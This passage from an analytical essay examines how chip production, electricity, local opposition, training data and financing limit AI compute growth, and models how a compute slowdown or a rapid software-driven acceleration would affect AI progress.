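AI can help get more wafers from existing factories or convert old production lines, as TSMC's engineers are already doing. It can also design better chips, but these still need factory capacity. During an acceleration that lasts a year or two, chip supply follows a nearly fixed schedule. Over a decade, new factories can keep raising supply, so construction time limits how fast compute grows but not how much can eventually be built.

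### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The world's AI chips and the equipment around them together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months over almost the same period. The ratio of these growth rates implies that each unit of power supports about 43 per cent more computation every year. Better algorithms also save electricity, because a model that needs half the computation uses about half the power.

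AI needs only a small part of the world's electricity, and that part can grow much faster than the total. A teaching model from Stanford treats energy as the binding limit, on the grounds that energy capacity grows by 15 per cent a year and usable compute grows only as fast as its slowest input (Liebig's law), but it applies that law to total energy capacity instead of AI's own supply. Even if AI's supply grew by only 15 per cent a year, efficiency gains would let computing capacity grow by about 64 per cent a year.

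The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. That is also growth of 15 per cent a year, but the total includes ordinary servers, so AI's use could grow faster. AI's use can't grow at the pace of the single-site record for long, because if it started from 30 gigawatts and doubled every ten months, it would reach all the electricity the world now generates in less than six years.

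Supplying a data centre with power takes longer than building it. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the International Energy Agency says a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. The queue is a negative feedback, since each new application adds to the work ahead of the next. Companies can avoid it by installing gas turbines on site, but in 2025 some manufacturers quoted waits of up to seven years for large turbines.

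Chips seem to be scarcer than power for now. TSMC sent staff to inspect American data centres and their power supply, and they reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC gains from optimism about AI, but it would also lose a great deal if it built factories for chips that its customers didn't have the power to run.

A late grid connection only delays the data centre that needs it. But if power plants and grids together expand more slowly than demand for chips, electricity will limit how fast compute can grow. A limit on the total amount of compute is much further off. AI could help engineers plan grids and run them closer to their limits, but expansion would still depend on getting transformers, turbines and permits.

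### Opposition near the sites

Many of those permits depend on people who live nearby. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of at least 20 cancellations in the first three months of 2026.

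These counts still don't show whether opposition is a negative feedback. The dollar totals mix cancellations with delays, and a few huge projects can dominate a quarter. Companies were also proposing more and more sites, so the share of projects that fail may not have risen.

Suppose that opponents stop 20 per cent of data centre projects when companies propose 100 a year, and that this share rises in proportion to the number proposed. Companies then complete 80 projects out of 100, 120 out of 200 and 125 out of 250. If they propose 300, opponents stop 60 per cent and only 120 go ahead. Verhulst's equation has the same arithmetic, with yearly additions peaking at half the carrying capacity. Here it limits how many data centres companies can add each year, while the total keeps rising.

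Companies can respond to local opposition by building bigger sites, paying residents more or moving elsewhere. About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so building more in other countries is an option. But finding land with power takes time, and companies may face opposition there too. Better AI would not obviously help them win planning votes, and it could make those votes harder to win if residents come to associate data centres with higher electricity bills or lost jobs.

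### Data that AI can and can't make

The best-known warning about data is that developers may run out of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the stock of usable public text was around 300 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Training with four times the compute takes twice the text, by the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its data. If training compute quadruples every year, the need for text therefore doubles every year. A developer that uses 30 trillion tokens today would need 300 trillion in a little over three years. People add new text much more slowly than that. Developers can delay a shortage by repeating good text or having a model rewrite it, but a rewritten article contains few facts that the original lacked.

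When a machine can check the answers to a task, AI can produce both the problems and the solutions it trains on. A model attempts a programming task many times, a test identifies the attempts that work, and the model trains on those. A correct solution takes ten attempts on average if the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 1,000 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Harder tasks therefore require more compute per solution, but a better model succeeds more often and so requires less. Whether this kind of data runs short depends on whether the tasks get harder faster than the models improve.

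The third kind of data comes from slow real-world outcomes, such as whether a drug helps patients or a business plan makes money. AI can run more trials at once, but it can't make a one-year trial finish in a month. Full training runs limit AI research in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress came from developers choosing, cleaning and creating better training material. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study estimated the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, instead find that most of it came from algorithms that learn more from each token, as if the developer had more text. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress "data-augmenting" and take the finding to imply that data won't become a bottleneck.

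The two positions are hard to separate with historical records. If a new model matches an old one after training on half as much text, the algorithm may be better at learning or the text may be better chosen, and the token count is the same either way. Training both old and new algorithms on both old and new data would test this directly.

If Millidge is right, a company that automates work on algorithms but still depends on people for good data has automated the less important part. But AI can also do much of the work on data, such as filtering text and writing practice problems, so his argument doesn't by itself imply a slowdown. It is another reason to expect the fastest progress in work that is easy to check.

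The supply of human text could therefore limit what models learn by imitation. For tasks whose answers can be checked, compute can make up for a shortage of data, so compute becomes the limit instead. Slow feedback sets a minimum generation time, which limits the rate of progress in anything that depends on that feedback.

### Money

Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by about 23 per cent a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of the year. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, and Microsoft's is not projected to do so until 2028. Revenue is growing more slowly still, by an average of 16.5 per cent in 2025 at four of the five companies, according to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending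 Doubts Rising* (2026).

Companies can keep spending more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in equity, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centre and chip programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

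The terms of the debt are less reassuring than the total. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on them if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of the debt with Broadcom's support, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the part without it, which also ranks lower for repayment. Both guarantors profit from the AI boom, so if revenue disappointed, their sales would suffer just when lenders were most likely to need their guarantees, and lenders could quickly stop providing credit.

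So far, revenue has risen fast enough to support more borrowing. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion by May 2026, and the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. But a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to Nvidia's chief executive, as reported by The Information. OpenAI internally forecasts low double-digit gigawatts in 2027, which could therefore require around $500 billion of new infrastructure, much of it on other companies' balance sheets.

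The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it keeps growing by 70 per cent a year while the world economy grows by 5 per cent in money terms, it will pass 4 per cent of output after three years and 11 per cent after five. All the world's investment, including housing, roads and factories, is about a quarter of output. Spending growth must therefore slow by the early 2030s, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

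Compute could keep growing even if spending on it grew more slowly. Epoch estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 5 per cent, purchases of computing power would grow by about 37 per cent a year and double every 27 months instead of every nine. Money would then limit how fast compute grows, but it could limit the total amount only if investors stopped replacing worn-out chips with more powerful ones.

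### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, but with experiment compute as the only research input. In the long run this gives

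growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experiment compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon.

The result holds only if γ stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single value of γ explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families, and 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on an unbalanced amount of data. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

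They then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the horizon doubled every seven months before 2028 and every 14 months after, a milestone two doublings past that date would come 14 months late, and one eight doublings past it would come 56 months late.

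The dates already look too late, because they extend a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months, whereas Tadepalli's figure since 2023 is 131 days. Anthropic's recent acceleration also raises doubts about the formula, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. More experiment compute could explain some of it, but probably not all. The model also assumes that no amount of AI labour can speed up research, which rules out a software explosion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes a milder view, in which compute limits slow the trend somewhat and more work on algorithms partly compensates.

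The proportional slowdown is more useful than the dates. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.37-fold a year, the time horizon would take about three times as long to double. That is a reasonable estimate if experiments are the bottleneck, but too pessimistic if AI researchers can make up for running fewer of them.

### A twelve-month acceleration

Suppose AI takes over software research and improves algorithmic efficiency about a thousandfold in 12 months. The first doubling takes a little over two months, and each later one takes 15 per cent less time than the one before. Meanwhile, the stock of chips doubles every seven or nine months because of factories that companies began building years earlier.

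| Months since the start | Software | Chips, 7-month doubling | Chips, 9-month doubling | Power from plants ordered at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | none |
| 5.8 | 8 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | none |
| 9.3 | 64 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | none |
| 12 | 1,024 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | none |

In the last 12 weeks, software improves 16-fold while the stock of chips grows by at most about 30 per cent. If software can improve this fast without many more chips, limits on physical supplies come too late to restrain it.

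The outcome changes if each doubling of software also needs 50 per cent more experiment compute, for instance because useful experiments get larger. If chips double every seven months, adding 50 per cent takes 4.1 months, so software could double only about three times in the year, a gain of less than eightfold. If chips double every nine months, the gain would be about fivefold. The acceleration would end within weeks, and software would then advance only as fast as the supply of chips allowed.

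In both cases, companies would have strong reasons to order more chip factories and power plants during the year. The first new factories would reach mass production three to five years after being ordered, and many of the power plants would take at least as long. If software had reached its limits by then, the new capacity would run more copies of AI that was no longer improving quickly. If experiments had been the bottleneck, the new capacity could start a second acceleration.
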